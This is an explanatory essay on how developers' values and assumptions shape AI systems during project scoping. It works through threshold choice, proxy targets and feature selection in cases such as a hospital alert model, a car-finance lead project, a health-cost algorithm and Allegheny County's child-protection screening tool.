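# Surfacing developers' values and assumptions when scoping AI projects

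## What it means for an AI system to carry its developers' values

People who build an AI system make many decisions that neither their data nor their technique can settle. One of the most common is where to set a threshold. Suppose a hospital orders a program that uses vital signs to estimate each patient's probability of a serious decline overnight. The program needs a cut-off above which it alerts a nurse. A programmer may leave the cut-off at 0.5, the default in much of the software for this kind of work, and afterwards nobody on the team may remember having decided anything. But the cut-off determines how many patients will decline without a warning and how often a nurse will respond to a false alarm. Records of vital signs cannot show how many extra false alarms are acceptable in order to catch one more decline.

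*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, defines an AI system as one that uses statistics or other mathematics to do tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, and that assists or replaces human judgement. A nurse deciding whom to visit first weighs one risk against another on the spot. When a program does part of that work, its developers have already done some of the weighing.

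A *value* is something people think is worth protecting or pursuing, such as safety, privacy, thrift or equal treatment. An *assumption* is a belief about facts, people or goals that a design depends on, stated or not. The hospital's program, for example, depends on the belief that nurses have time to answer alerts. A *value-laden choice*, such as where to set the threshold, is one that data and technique do not settle and that favours some values or people over others. An *embedded value* is one that the finished system tends to promote or protect in use, whether or not its developers intended it.

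Looking for values during design goes back to value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed at the University of Washington from the late 1980s. It combines conceptual work on who has a stake in a technology, empirical study of what those people care about, and technical study of how a design helps or hinders them. It also considers people who are affected by the technology but never use it, such as the hospital's patients. Later methods, such as value-based engineering, turned the idea into a fixed procedure. The ethicist Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that the method treats whatever people consider important as a value, and so fails to separate preferences from moral values. The objection applies to any list of a team's values, since the list can show what the team cared about but not whether the team was right to care about it.

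### What happens in project scoping

Teams make the largest of these choices during *project scoping*, when they settle the problem, the goal, the people concerned and whether to build at all. The standard description of the process in commercial data work is *CRISP-DM 1.0*, a guide that an industry consortium published in 2000. It divides a project into six phases, starting with "business understanding". In this phase, the analyst first finds out what the customer really wants, because a team that skips this step may put great effort into finding "the right answers to the wrong questions". The analyst then lists the resources, requirements, assumptions, constraints, risks and costs, translates the business goal into a technical one, and writes a project plan.

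The translation of the business goal into a technical one deserves the closest look. In the guide's example, the business wants to increase catalogue sales to existing customers. The technical goal becomes predicting how many widgets a customer will buy, given three years of purchases, the price, and details such as age, salary and city. The number of widgets is the *target variable*, the quantity the model learns to predict. Whoever made this translation assumed that past purchases are a good guide to future ones, and accepted that a customer's age and salary may affect how the shop treats that customer. In public services, the same step can involve a chain of proxies (measurable stand-ins for things nobody can observe directly), as in tools that screen reports of child abuse.

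The consortium told analysts to make even implicit assumptions explicit and to take special care over those that nobody can verify. But its examples were that the data must include enough customers over 50 and that a software tool will cost less than $1,000. It listed ethical limits as constraints, along with shortages of time and resources, and its cost-benefit analysis compared the project's costs with the benefits to the business. One early activity was to check whether the business still needed persuading about data mining and, if so, to prepare presentations. A team could follow all of this, write down many assumptions, and never ask who might be worse off because of the system or whether to build it.

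### Intended, embodied and realised values

Even a team that names its values may not get them into the product. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel therefore distinguishes three kinds of value. *Intended* values are the ones designers aim for, and *realised* values are the ones that come about when people use the system. A value is *embodied* if the designers designed the system for it and proper use serves it because of that design. By this definition, a sea dike embodies safety, but a badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, even though its makers intended it to. A bread knife can kill, but van de Poel does not say it embodies killing, because nobody designed it for that purpose.

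Results alone are a poor basis for judging a system, because they arrive only after release and can mislead. One fatal crash does not prove that a self-driving car is unsafe, since misuse or freak conditions may have caused it. The distinction also helps a team decide what to fix. If the hospital's alerts are well designed but nurses have muted them, the hospital should change how people use the program. If the alerts come too late to help, the design is at fault. If the alerts keep waking patients who are well, the team may have to add rest to the values it set out to protect.

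Van de Poel's account has difficulty with effects that are unintended but constant. His example is a recommender system that is built to serve its customers but steadily puts them in filter bubbles. By his two tests, the system does not embody disrespect for truth, because no one designed it for that. He still requires intention, because without that requirement the bread knife would embody murder. His solution is that designers who see a harm recur then have a duty to redesign the system, and that it fails to embody a good value until they do.

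That may be a fair way to assign responsibility, but it gives less help to a team at the scoping stage, which is trying to find effects that no one has noticed yet. The definition of an embedded value therefore leaves intention out. Van de Poel foresaw that this might let in every possible misuse. The definition says "tends to" in order to exclude rare misuses, such as killing someone with a bread knife, while still covering the recommender, which narrows its customers' reading every day.

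Unintended effects do have traceable origins. In 1996 Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems by source, and *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) applies their categories to machine learning. The hospital could meet all of them:

- *Pre-existing bias* comes from society, through the data or through the designers' own attitudes. If staff used to take some patients' complaints less seriously, they wrote fewer of them down, and a model that learns from the records will underrate those patients' risk.
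- *Technical bias* comes from the limits of the tools. If the program averages readings over an hour, it will miss patients whose trouble shows in short, sharp dips.
- *Emergent bias* appears in use. The hospital may extend the program to a maternity ward, where normal readings differ from those of the patients in the original data.

Statistical methods suit pre-existing bias reasonably well, but *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* argues for looking beyond that kind of bias. One reason is that an initial bias can grow when a system keeps adjusting to people's responses, such as clicks and likes. A data audit before launch would not catch that growth.

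### Whether a thing can hold a value at all

The discussion so far assumes that a thing can embody values, but many people who work with technology disagree. "No object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself," wrote the mathematician Hannah Fry, whom Heyndels (2023) quotes in *Technology and Neutrality*. In the strong form Heyndels describes, the neutrality thesis holds that technological artifacts *cannot* embody moral values. A single possible counterexample would refute that claim, so its opponents do not have to show that every artifact embodies moral values.

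*“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (Pitt, 2014) gives the fullest defence of the view that technology is value-neutral. Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves people to act. Materials such as steel and concrete do not endorse anything. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument from two premises. The first is that talk of values in artifacts is trivial unless an observer can identify the values from the artifact. The second is that no observer can. Pitt imagines a drawing of a road overpass and asks the reader to point to the value in it. A reader who points to the clearance height is pointing to a distance. The drawing has many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to call one of them a human value and the others engineering. It is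 also unclear whose value it would be, since a university president, a football player and a student may each see something different in the same stadium.

Pitt took the overpass example from Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). According to Winner, Robert Moses, who ran public works in New York for decades, had some two hundred overpasses on Long Island built very low to keep twelve-foot buses off his parkways. A few had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. In Winner's account, this kept poor and black New Yorkers who relied on buses from reaching Jones Beach, while white families with cars could drive there. Miller and Heyndels both acknowledge that other scholars dispute this history, so the example is weak evidence, though it can still serve as a thought experiment.

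Winner's tomato harvester is better evidence and closer to how most software comes about. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picks a row of tomatoes in one pass and saves five to seven dollars a ton. It cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. As far as Winner knew, nobody accused the developers of a plot. They worked in a research system that had long favoured large farms, and they solved the problem they were given.

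Winner also makes a bolder claim, that some technologies are political by nature, such as the atom bomb, which needs a rigid chain of command under any government. He is more cautious about this claim and does not decide whether railways or refineries truly *require* central control. He also grants that the surrounding social and economic system matters, and he offers his view as a complement to explanations based on that system. He accepts that in most of his cases someone could have built a similar device with very different political results. Pitt's argument allows that artifacts may have values in some trivial sense, and it does not apply to the values of the people who order, design and use them.

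In reply to Pitt, Miller proposes that an artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, certain physical features are necessary to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. He has in mind features like the bars that divide a city bench into single seats and so stop homeless people from sleeping on it. Heyndels objects to Pitt's starting point, arguing that describing an overpass only as bricks and distances leaves out its function, and that without a function it is just an object and not an artifact.

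Pitt's question about the drawing also has a plainer answer. Changing the depth of the roadbed by a few inches doesn't affect who can reach the beach, but changing the clearance by three feet does. This is a principled way to tell the two numbers apart, and it also works for software, where a team can alter a setting and count who gains and who loses. The dispute matters less for scoping a project than its intensity suggests, because even if Pitt is right that only the people hold values, they are still the ones to ask.

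### Inductive risk and the threshold rule

Philosophers of science discussed the threshold problem long before machine learning. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Wavell, in the journal *Zygon*, quotes Rudner's examples. People would want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project scientists had required it to be that the first atomic explosion would not run out of control, and why they had not required a higher probability.

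Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, traces the name to Carl Hempel, who used "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The argument was a problem for philosophers who wanted to keep science free of values. As Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, they accepted that values could influence how scientists come upon ideas, but held that only reason and evidence should justify those ideas. Rudner argued that justifying them also involves a value judgement. Douglas concludes that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set their burden of proof accordingly.

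One reply was that scientists should report probabilities and let others act on them, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Rudner had foreseen this and answered that settling on a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct. The hospital could similarly show nurses the probability without setting a threshold. Nurses would then decide at the bedside when a probability is high enough to act on, which is quite possibly better. But the developers would still have decided that the data were clean enough and the model accurate enough to show nurses a probability at all.

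Where a system does need a threshold, the costs of the two errors determine it. Let p be the probability that a patient will decline. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, an alert for a patient who would have been fine, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, silence about a patient who then declines. Correct decisions cost nothing. An alert is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Silence is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The alert is the cheaper option when

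(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and so the rule is to flag a case when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false alarm and a missed patient each carry a loss of 1, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If a missed patient carries a loss of 4 instead, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. For a patient whose probability of decline is 0.3, equal losses give an expected loss of 0.7 for an alert and 0.3 for no alert, so the program should not alert the nurse. With losses of 1 and 4, the same model should alert the nurse to the same patient, because the expected loss is still 0.7 for an alert but is now 1.2 for no alert.

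The rule is at least as useful in reverse, for inferring a team's values from its threshold. A threshold t is right only if a missed case is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm. A team that leaves the threshold at the default of 0.5 has therefore treated the two errors as equally bad, and one that sets it at 0.9 has treated a false alarm as nine times worse than a missed case, though few hospital teams would openly state either judgment.

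The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about three in ten patients who score 0.3 do decline. The harm from a false alarm and the harm from a missed case must each be roughly the same from one patient to the next. The ward must also have enough staff to answer every alert. If it can manage only ten visits a night, the staffing budget determines the threshold, and the value judgement lies in that budget. The algebra also doesn't help anyone choose C_FN. Someone has to weigh a few minutes of a nurse's time against a patient's possible death on the same scale.

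### Why early choices are cheaper to change

A programmer can change a threshold in a minute, but the target variable is much harder to change. Suppose the team trained its model to predict transfers to intensive care, because the hospital's records list those, and learned a year later that many patients decline without being transferred. During scoping, the team could have corrected this by rewriting a sentence. Now it would have to relabel the records, retrain and retest the model, and persuade nurses to trust a program that behaves differently.

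*CRISP-DM 1.0* repeats a common estimate that data preparation takes 50 to 70 per cent of a project's time and effort, and business understanding only 10 to 20 per cent. These figures are rough rules of thumb, but most of the work does come after the team has set its goal, and much of it is wasted if the goal then changes.

Winner held that people have by far the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technology, and that equipment, investment and habit then take that freedom away. In *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, a 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Ricky Mouser describes a similar pattern in fairness research. Several families of fairness metrics compete, each based on a different idea of fairness. Most researchers search quickly, adopt the metrics used in the most popular papers and try to beat the scores. Some metrics have become standard more or less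 by chance, and they have framed the discussion long before ethicists or regulators join it.

A team that decides early does so when it knows least about its system, so it cannot foresee every case. CRISP-DM allows for this by having analysts return to their list of assumptions in the second phase, after they have looked at the data but before they have built anything on it.

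## Where values enter between a project's goal and the finished system

A team that starts with a goal still has to choose a target variable, a proxy if nobody can observe the target directly, the data, the features (the individual facts the model takes as input), a measure of success, a threshold, and a way of showing the result to users. The early part of this work is *problem formulation*, turning a loose goal into a task that a model can perform. At every step the team has several workable options and chooses between them for reasons other than the data. Those reasons are often convenience or cost, which are also values, though teams seldom list them as such.

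### Goals and target variables

Some goals are open to objection before anyone collects data. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) discusses American universities that use prediction to attract the brightest students for the least financial aid. A university can take a $20,000 scholarship that would have covered one poor student's tuition and split it into discounts for four wealthier students, who would otherwise go elsewhere and will pay the rest of their fees. Over four years, the university gains an extra $240,000. If it had instead sought the most diverse intake that reaches a certain graduation rate, the same applicants' records would have produced a different list. The choice between these goals cannot be derived from the records, and in this case the university's interest in revenue decided it.

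Even when nobody objects to a project's goal, someone has to choose a target variable for it. Suppose an employer wants to hire "good" sales staff, by which it may mean personable people. Sales figures are easier to monitor, so the model ends up predicting sales. Another target might serve the business just as well and turn away fewer applicants from one sex or ethnic group, but the employer will find it only by looking for it.

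Proxies can also hide their own errors. Police forces and courts have used arrests as a proxy for crime, although arrests are a racially skewed record of who commits it. A model that learns from arrests will reproduce the skew. Its developers will probably test it on more arrest records, and it will do well, because the test measures how well it predicts arrests.

### How a car-finance company redefined a good lead

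Passi and Barocas observed a team formulating a problem. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company from June to November 2017, and the research produced more than 50 interviews and over 400 pages of field notes. Their most detailed case is a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects information online from people who want a car loan but have a poor credit score (between 300 and 600) or a short credit history. Car dealers pay for this information, which the trade calls leads. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the leads' quality so that dealers would keep buying them.

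Nobody had defined lead quality. Some staff thought it depended on a person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, so quality came to mean *financeability*, the likelihood that the person could get a loan. Since each dealer had its own approval process, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them.

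That task needed records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers reported whom they had approved, and they had little incentive to do so. The data scientists advised the company to start collecting this information. In the meantime, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

The data scientists had rough credit scores for about a tenth of the leads. The law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, and people had no reason to give consent to a company that made no lending decisions. Some of CarCorp's partners supplied approximate ranges instead, and the data scientists hoped to learn from these and predict the rest. But the suppliers' ranges didn't match, so one might use 476–525 and another 451–500. The business analysts then proposed sorting people into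 just two groups, below 500 and above it, because market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan. The model would now predict which side of 500 a person's score fell on, rather than which dealer would lend to them.

The shortcut failed because of the range 476–525. A record with that range does not show whether the person is above or below 500, so the data scientist had no correct answer to train the model on. Too many records fell in this range, and they mattered most, because CarCorp wanted to find people just above 500. The data scientist tried many ways of separating them, and the best did slightly better than chance. Free tax data by zip code did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but could not tell whether it would help without buying it first, and decided against it. Two months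 later the company halted the project for lack of progress.

The data scientist blamed the data. A business analyst blamed the problem itself. He said nearly everyone who applied to CarCorp had bad credit, for many reasons, such as divorce or gambling, that a form does not capture. This explained why credit scores are hard to predict, but the discussion no longer addressed whether they were the right thing to predict.

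The two formulations would have treated borrowers differently. Matching gives most people some chance of reaching a dealer, but it repeats any biases in the dealers' past decisions. Sorting at 500 shuts out everyone below 500, including people whom dealers might have financed before, though it could also send dealers some customers they used to pass over. Passi and Barocas do not think either is obviously fairer, since that depends on whether widening access to loans matters more than changing dealers' habits. Nobody at CarCorp debated this, and the choice was based on which data were available and how much more data would cost.

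This is a single project that never reached a customer. The researchers picked it because problem formulation was unusually visible in it, and they report similar dynamics in the company's other projects. The case is good evidence of how such choices happen, but not of how common they are or how much harm they do.

### Health cost as a proxy for health need

A study of American hospitals measured the harm from using cost as a proxy for medical need. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial program to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The program ranked patients by how much their care would probably cost in the coming year. Cost is a tempting proxy because insurers record it for everyone and sick people's care usually costs more.

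Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, examined the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The program predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the program automatically selected people for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Removing this gap would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

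The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the program's manufacturer, the researchers also tried a target that combined health and cost, which cut their measure of bias by 84 per cent. The figures describe one product in the mid-2010s, but they isolate the effect of the target unusually well because little else changed between the models. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor receives few diagnoses.

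### What the Allegheny tool predicts

The best-documented example of the whole sequence is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which has been used in child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, since August 2016. When someone reports suspected child neglect, the tool scores each child in the household from 1 to 20, and a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation for every report of abuse or severe neglect, so the tool does not affect that decision.

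Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017) wanted their tool to predict future harm to the child. In *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, they explain why they could not predict it directly. They would have needed to follow children for whom the county had not intervened after a report, and no such records exist. Official findings of neglect were not very meaningfully defined for these reports. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare, with 21 usable cases in about five years. So they chose two events that the county recorded: another report about a child after the county had declined to investigate, and placement in foster care within two years of an investigation.

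The second version, used from late 2018, kept only foster care. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that repeat reports were less closely related to serious abuse and neglect. It adds that the first reports from the community are the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so predicting more of them would probably over-represent Black children.

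The authorities decide whether to place a child in foster care, so critics say the tool predicts what the agency will do. The county replies that a judge makes the decision, with lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency. That is only partly convincing, because the judge sees only the cases the agency brings. Hospital records are stronger evidence for the county, because they show that the score tracks some harm that the agency has no part in recording. Of the children who scored 20, 0.65 per cent went to hospital for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 per cent of those who scored 1.

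Even so, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". It does not mention that the model predicts removal from home, or that somebody decided to treat removal as equivalent to harm.

### Data and features

The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, obtained the county's data and audited the tool. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) quotes one of the county's aims, to "make decisions based on as much information as possible". The county's data warehouse linked 21 sources, including jail bookings, juvenile probation, and publicly funded treatment for mental illness and addiction. It held records of parents who went to public clinics but not of those who paid for private therapy. Using all the available data therefore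 subjected families who depend on public services to more scrutiny.

The makers of the first version chose among more than 800 possible features using the *t-ratio*, the size of a feature's estimated effect divided by the uncertainty in that estimate. First they dropped every feature with a t-ratio below 1.6. Then they drew 50 random samples, each with 30 per cent of the records, re-estimated the model on each, and kept features with t-ratios above 2.2. This left 112 features. In footnotes, Vaithianathan and colleagues call both cut-offs "rather arbitrary" and say they tried higher and lower ones.

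The ACLU researchers point out that such a cut-off could determine whether a parent's psychiatric diagnosis counts towards an investigation, although the footnotes do not show how many families' scores would have changed with a different cut-off. The second version used another method, LASSO, which reduces the weights of less useful features, many of them to zero. The audit's measurements come from an update of that version, tested on reports from 2010 to 2014, so they apply to a later model than the one the footnotes describe.

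Some features are also permanent. For example, a parent cannot change whether anyone in the household has *ever* been in the county jail, which the model uses regardless of the charge or whether a conviction followed. Someone had been in the jail in 65 per cent of households with a Black member and 40 per cent of other households.

### What counts as success

The developers judged their models mainly by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen child who later went into foster care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the model always ranks such a pair correctly.

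When the ACLU researchers retrained the model without juvenile-probation data, its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, which means it would rank about two fewer pairs correctly in a thousand random pairs. But removing the data cut the share of households with a Black member labelled high risk by over 10 per cent. Of these households, 27 per cent had someone with a juvenile-probation record, compared with 9 per cent of other households. Removing the mental-health and addiction data also made little difference to the AUC. With those data included, some people scored up to three points higher than others who were otherwise identical, only because the alleged perpetrator had a history of treatment.

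The county has said that every factor in the first version has significant predictive power. This can be true alongside the audit's finding, because other features may carry much of the same information. The AUC also averages over all pairs of children, whereas the county acts mostly on the highest scores, and two models with almost the same AUC can disagree about which children score highest. The audit therefore shows that the makers had very little reason, by their own measure, to keep the probation records, but it does not prove that the records are useless for finding the children in most danger.

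The county decided that the first version could use race if this substantively improved accuracy. Race raised the AUC only from 0.760 to 0.765, so the county left it out. Probation records, which are three times as common in Black households, raised the AUC by only 0.002. The two gains come from different versions, and race has a special legal status that probation does not. Still, a team that had written its rule down would have had to explain why it applied the rule to race but not to probation records.

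Developers also have to decide whose results to count when they measure accuracy. The tool's makers reported accuracy using individual children's results, but call screeners see one result for the whole household. When the ACLU researchers measured the tool in ways closer to how staff use it, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and wider racial gaps.

### The threshold and the display

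The model produces a probability for each child, which the tool converts into a rank. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5 per cent of the children in the test data. Fewer than half of the children with that score went into foster care, although the score sounds close to certainty. A 2018 paper by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, including one of the tool's makers, called the choice of twenty equal groups "not a principled decision".

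If any child in the household scores 18 or more and at least one is under 16, the report falls under the "high-risk protocol", and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides it. As with the imagined overnight alerts for nurses, the right threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless investigation. The county's stated aim for its first mandatory threshold was to catch as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury. Taken literally, that would mean investigating everyone. Vaithianathan and colleagues recognise that investigations can harm families and that society should want fewer of them, and they call the threshold for acting "admittedly normative", meaning it rests on a value judgement. Of the 18 past calls they could score about children who later died or nearly died from maltreatment, half scored below 15. A threshold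 low enough to catch those calls would have sent investigators to far more homes.

The last choice is what to show the screener. The ACLU researchers imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the youngest. The tool could display all three scores, only the youngest child's 5, or only the highest score, 18. Under the county's policy, the screener sees a high-risk label with no number, and so cannot tell that the label comes from the 15-year-old's score. The county says it scores all the children because staff must assess every child in the home, and because which child the records name as the victim is somewhat arbitrary. Those are good reasons to calculate three scores, but they do not explain why the screener should see only the label based on the highest.

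Taking the highest score among a household's children raises the risk rating of large families. About 15 per cent of children score 18 to 20. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of three children falls in that group would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent. Siblings share much of their family's history, so the real figure is lower, though still above 15 per cent. The audit found that when each child has a separate score, Black and non-Black families are spread similarly over most of the scale. Under the household policy, the tool would label 33 per cent of Black households and 20 per cent of non-Black households high risk. Family size does not account for the gap, since Black households also score higher than non-Black households with the same number of children.

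A label is not yet an investigation. With the first version, supervisors let only 61 per cent of the "mandatory" cases go forward.

### The county's defence

The county defends the tool by comparing it with the earlier process, in which screeners searched the records by hand and had no common way of weighing what they found. According to the county, those screeners turned away about one in four of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones. The comparison is partly circular because "risk" here means the tool's own score. Later outcomes give it some support, since only 1 per cent of those low-risk investigations led to foster care within two years. An ethics review that the county commissioned also endorsed the tool.

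The most recent evidence on race favours the county. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied almost 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Afterwards the gap was about 3.3 points smaller. The gap in removals from home within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or 48 per cent. Judged by later removals, wrong decisions to investigate and wrong decisions not to investigate both became rarer for Black and white children.

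Two of the three authors helped build the tool, which is a reason for caution, but they got a similar answer on removals when they checked it against reports that the tool could not have affected because the law requires the county to investigate them. In a 2024 research review, Allegheny County Department of Human Services cited a larger reduction in the removal gap, 73 per cent, from an earlier draft of the study, but that figure covered only families the county had investigated. An independent evaluation by Stanford University, summarised in the county's FAQ, found smaller racial gaps in the cases the county opened, but no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent, which was one of the county's main aims.

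These results are compatible with the audit. The ACLU researchers examined which households the design labels as high risk, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared what staff did with the tool to what they had done without it. A tool can label Black households as high risk more often and still narrow the gap in staff decisions, if those decisions were more uneven without it.

The main disagreements are over whether removal from home is an acceptable stand-in for harm, and whether it makes sense to judge the tool apart from the people who use it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the tool on its own flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation. County officials called that work "hypothetical" because social workers can always override the score, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Pulitzer Center.

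The county has not publicly disputed or accepted the audit's figures on accuracy or household labels. The ACLU researchers asked for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published. Youth Today noted that the county also did not answer detailed questions from reporters about the audit. The county's 2024 review does not mention the audit.

The tool was still in use in October 2026. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) published a report that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. The local television station WPXI reported that a federal judge ruled on 31 March 2026 that a disabled couple whose daughter the county had removed could proceed with their lawsuit. The tool is not a defendant, but the advocacy group NCCPR (2026) expects the tool's role to come up if the case reaches trial.

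### Which choices have a right answer

Some problems in this sequence were errors rather than value judgements, and a competent engineer of any political persuasion would have fixed them. The county first published too high an AUC for the tool because the makers had incorrectly split the data for testing, and later corrected the figure to 70 per cent. Some of the tool's code looked for information in the county's final records when staff had so far entered it only in temporary ones. And when the categories for psychiatric diagnoses changed, some features no longer meant what they had meant in the training data.

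A team can separate its technical choices from its value choices by asking whether perfect data and unlimited skill would settle them. Even if CarCorp had known exactly whose credit scores were above 500, it would still have had to decide whether to drop everyone below. Similarly, perfect records would give Allegheny County each child's true chance of removal, but the county would still have to decide how high that chance must be before it sends an investigator.

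Many choices involve both a technical question and a value judgment, and teams tend to report only the technical part. The developers tested whether including race improved the AUC, and it was the county that decided the use of race should depend on that result. In choosing LASSO, the developers compared several methods on accuracy, but they also gave weight to how easily the county could run and check the model, and testing cannot determine how much accuracy that convenience is worth.

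The feature cut-off of 2.2 is harder to classify. No statistical theory requires it, but it may have barely affected the scores. A multiverse analysis, which reruns the model under every defensible combination of choices, could show whether it did. The team could keep 2.2 if almost no family's label changed, but if many did, someone with the authority to set child-protection policy should choose the number.

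## How far builders' outlooks change what they build

The makers of the Allegheny tool set their feature cut-off at 2.2. Another team with the same records might have set it at 2 or 2.5, dropped the probation data, and flagged different families. A developer's *positionality*, meaning how their social position, training and experience shape what they notice and take for granted, probably affects such choices, but there is little direct evidence. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger‑Schons (2024), in *‘It wasn’t me’*, describe a significant gap in what researchers know about how programmers' personal characteristics influence their design choices. One way to fill it is to give many people the same task and data and compare what they produce.

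### Seventy-one teams and one question

In a well-known social science study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 158 researchers in 71 teams data from the same international opinion surveys. They asked the teams whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and housing. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, with estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, and "no two teams arrived at the same set of numerical results".

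Before the analysis began, the organisers had also asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. At first they concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same 1,253 estimates and concluded that researchers' views on immigration did help explain the differences. They argued that the earlier analysis had held the teams' design choices constant, which removes most of the effect of ideology if ideology influences results through those choices. It is like testing whether impatience causes car accidents by comparing only drivers who travel at the same speed.

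In Borjas and Breznau's analysis, a positive estimate means that more immigration goes with more support for social programmes. The 31 pro-immigration teams' estimates averaged 0.014, the moderate teams' −0.008 and the nine anti-immigration teams' −0.019. These averages are close, but 11.9 per cent of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8 per cent of the pro-immigration teams'. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for each team's size, experience and academic disciplines, the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams grew from 0.033 to 0.085. That is the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the adjusted estimates.

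They attributed about two-thirds of the adjusted gap to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge the survey's questions about different programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as yearly arrivals minus departures
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every country in the survey
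- whether to include the 2016 survey.

None of these mattered much alone. The pattern does not require dishonesty. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers have limited time and may stop looking once they find a result that makes an appealing story.

### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced these numbers but argued that they rest on a coding error. The adjustment for academic discipline compares teams only with others in the same category, so a team alone in its category contributes nothing to the estimated effect of ideology. Four teams dropped out this way, along with 80 estimates that contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines to bring those teams back, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared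 when they used the outcome measure and weights from the 2022 study.

Auspurg and Brüderl also questioned the adjustment for discipline, and the Substack post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes their objection at length. Without the adjustment, the link between ideology and results is close to zero. An adjustment can reveal a hidden link, but here the disciplines with more pro-immigration researchers would also have to favour methods that give more negative estimates. Auspurg and Brüderl say the original paper never explains why they would. Borjas and Breznau had defended the adjustment because disciplines differ in both their methods and their politics, which is a reason to adjust but does not explain the direction of the change.

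In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and say their critics offer no new evidence that warrants a correction. They had already acknowledged that the sample was small, that only nine teams were anti-immigration, and that the researchers' opinions were not randomly assigned.

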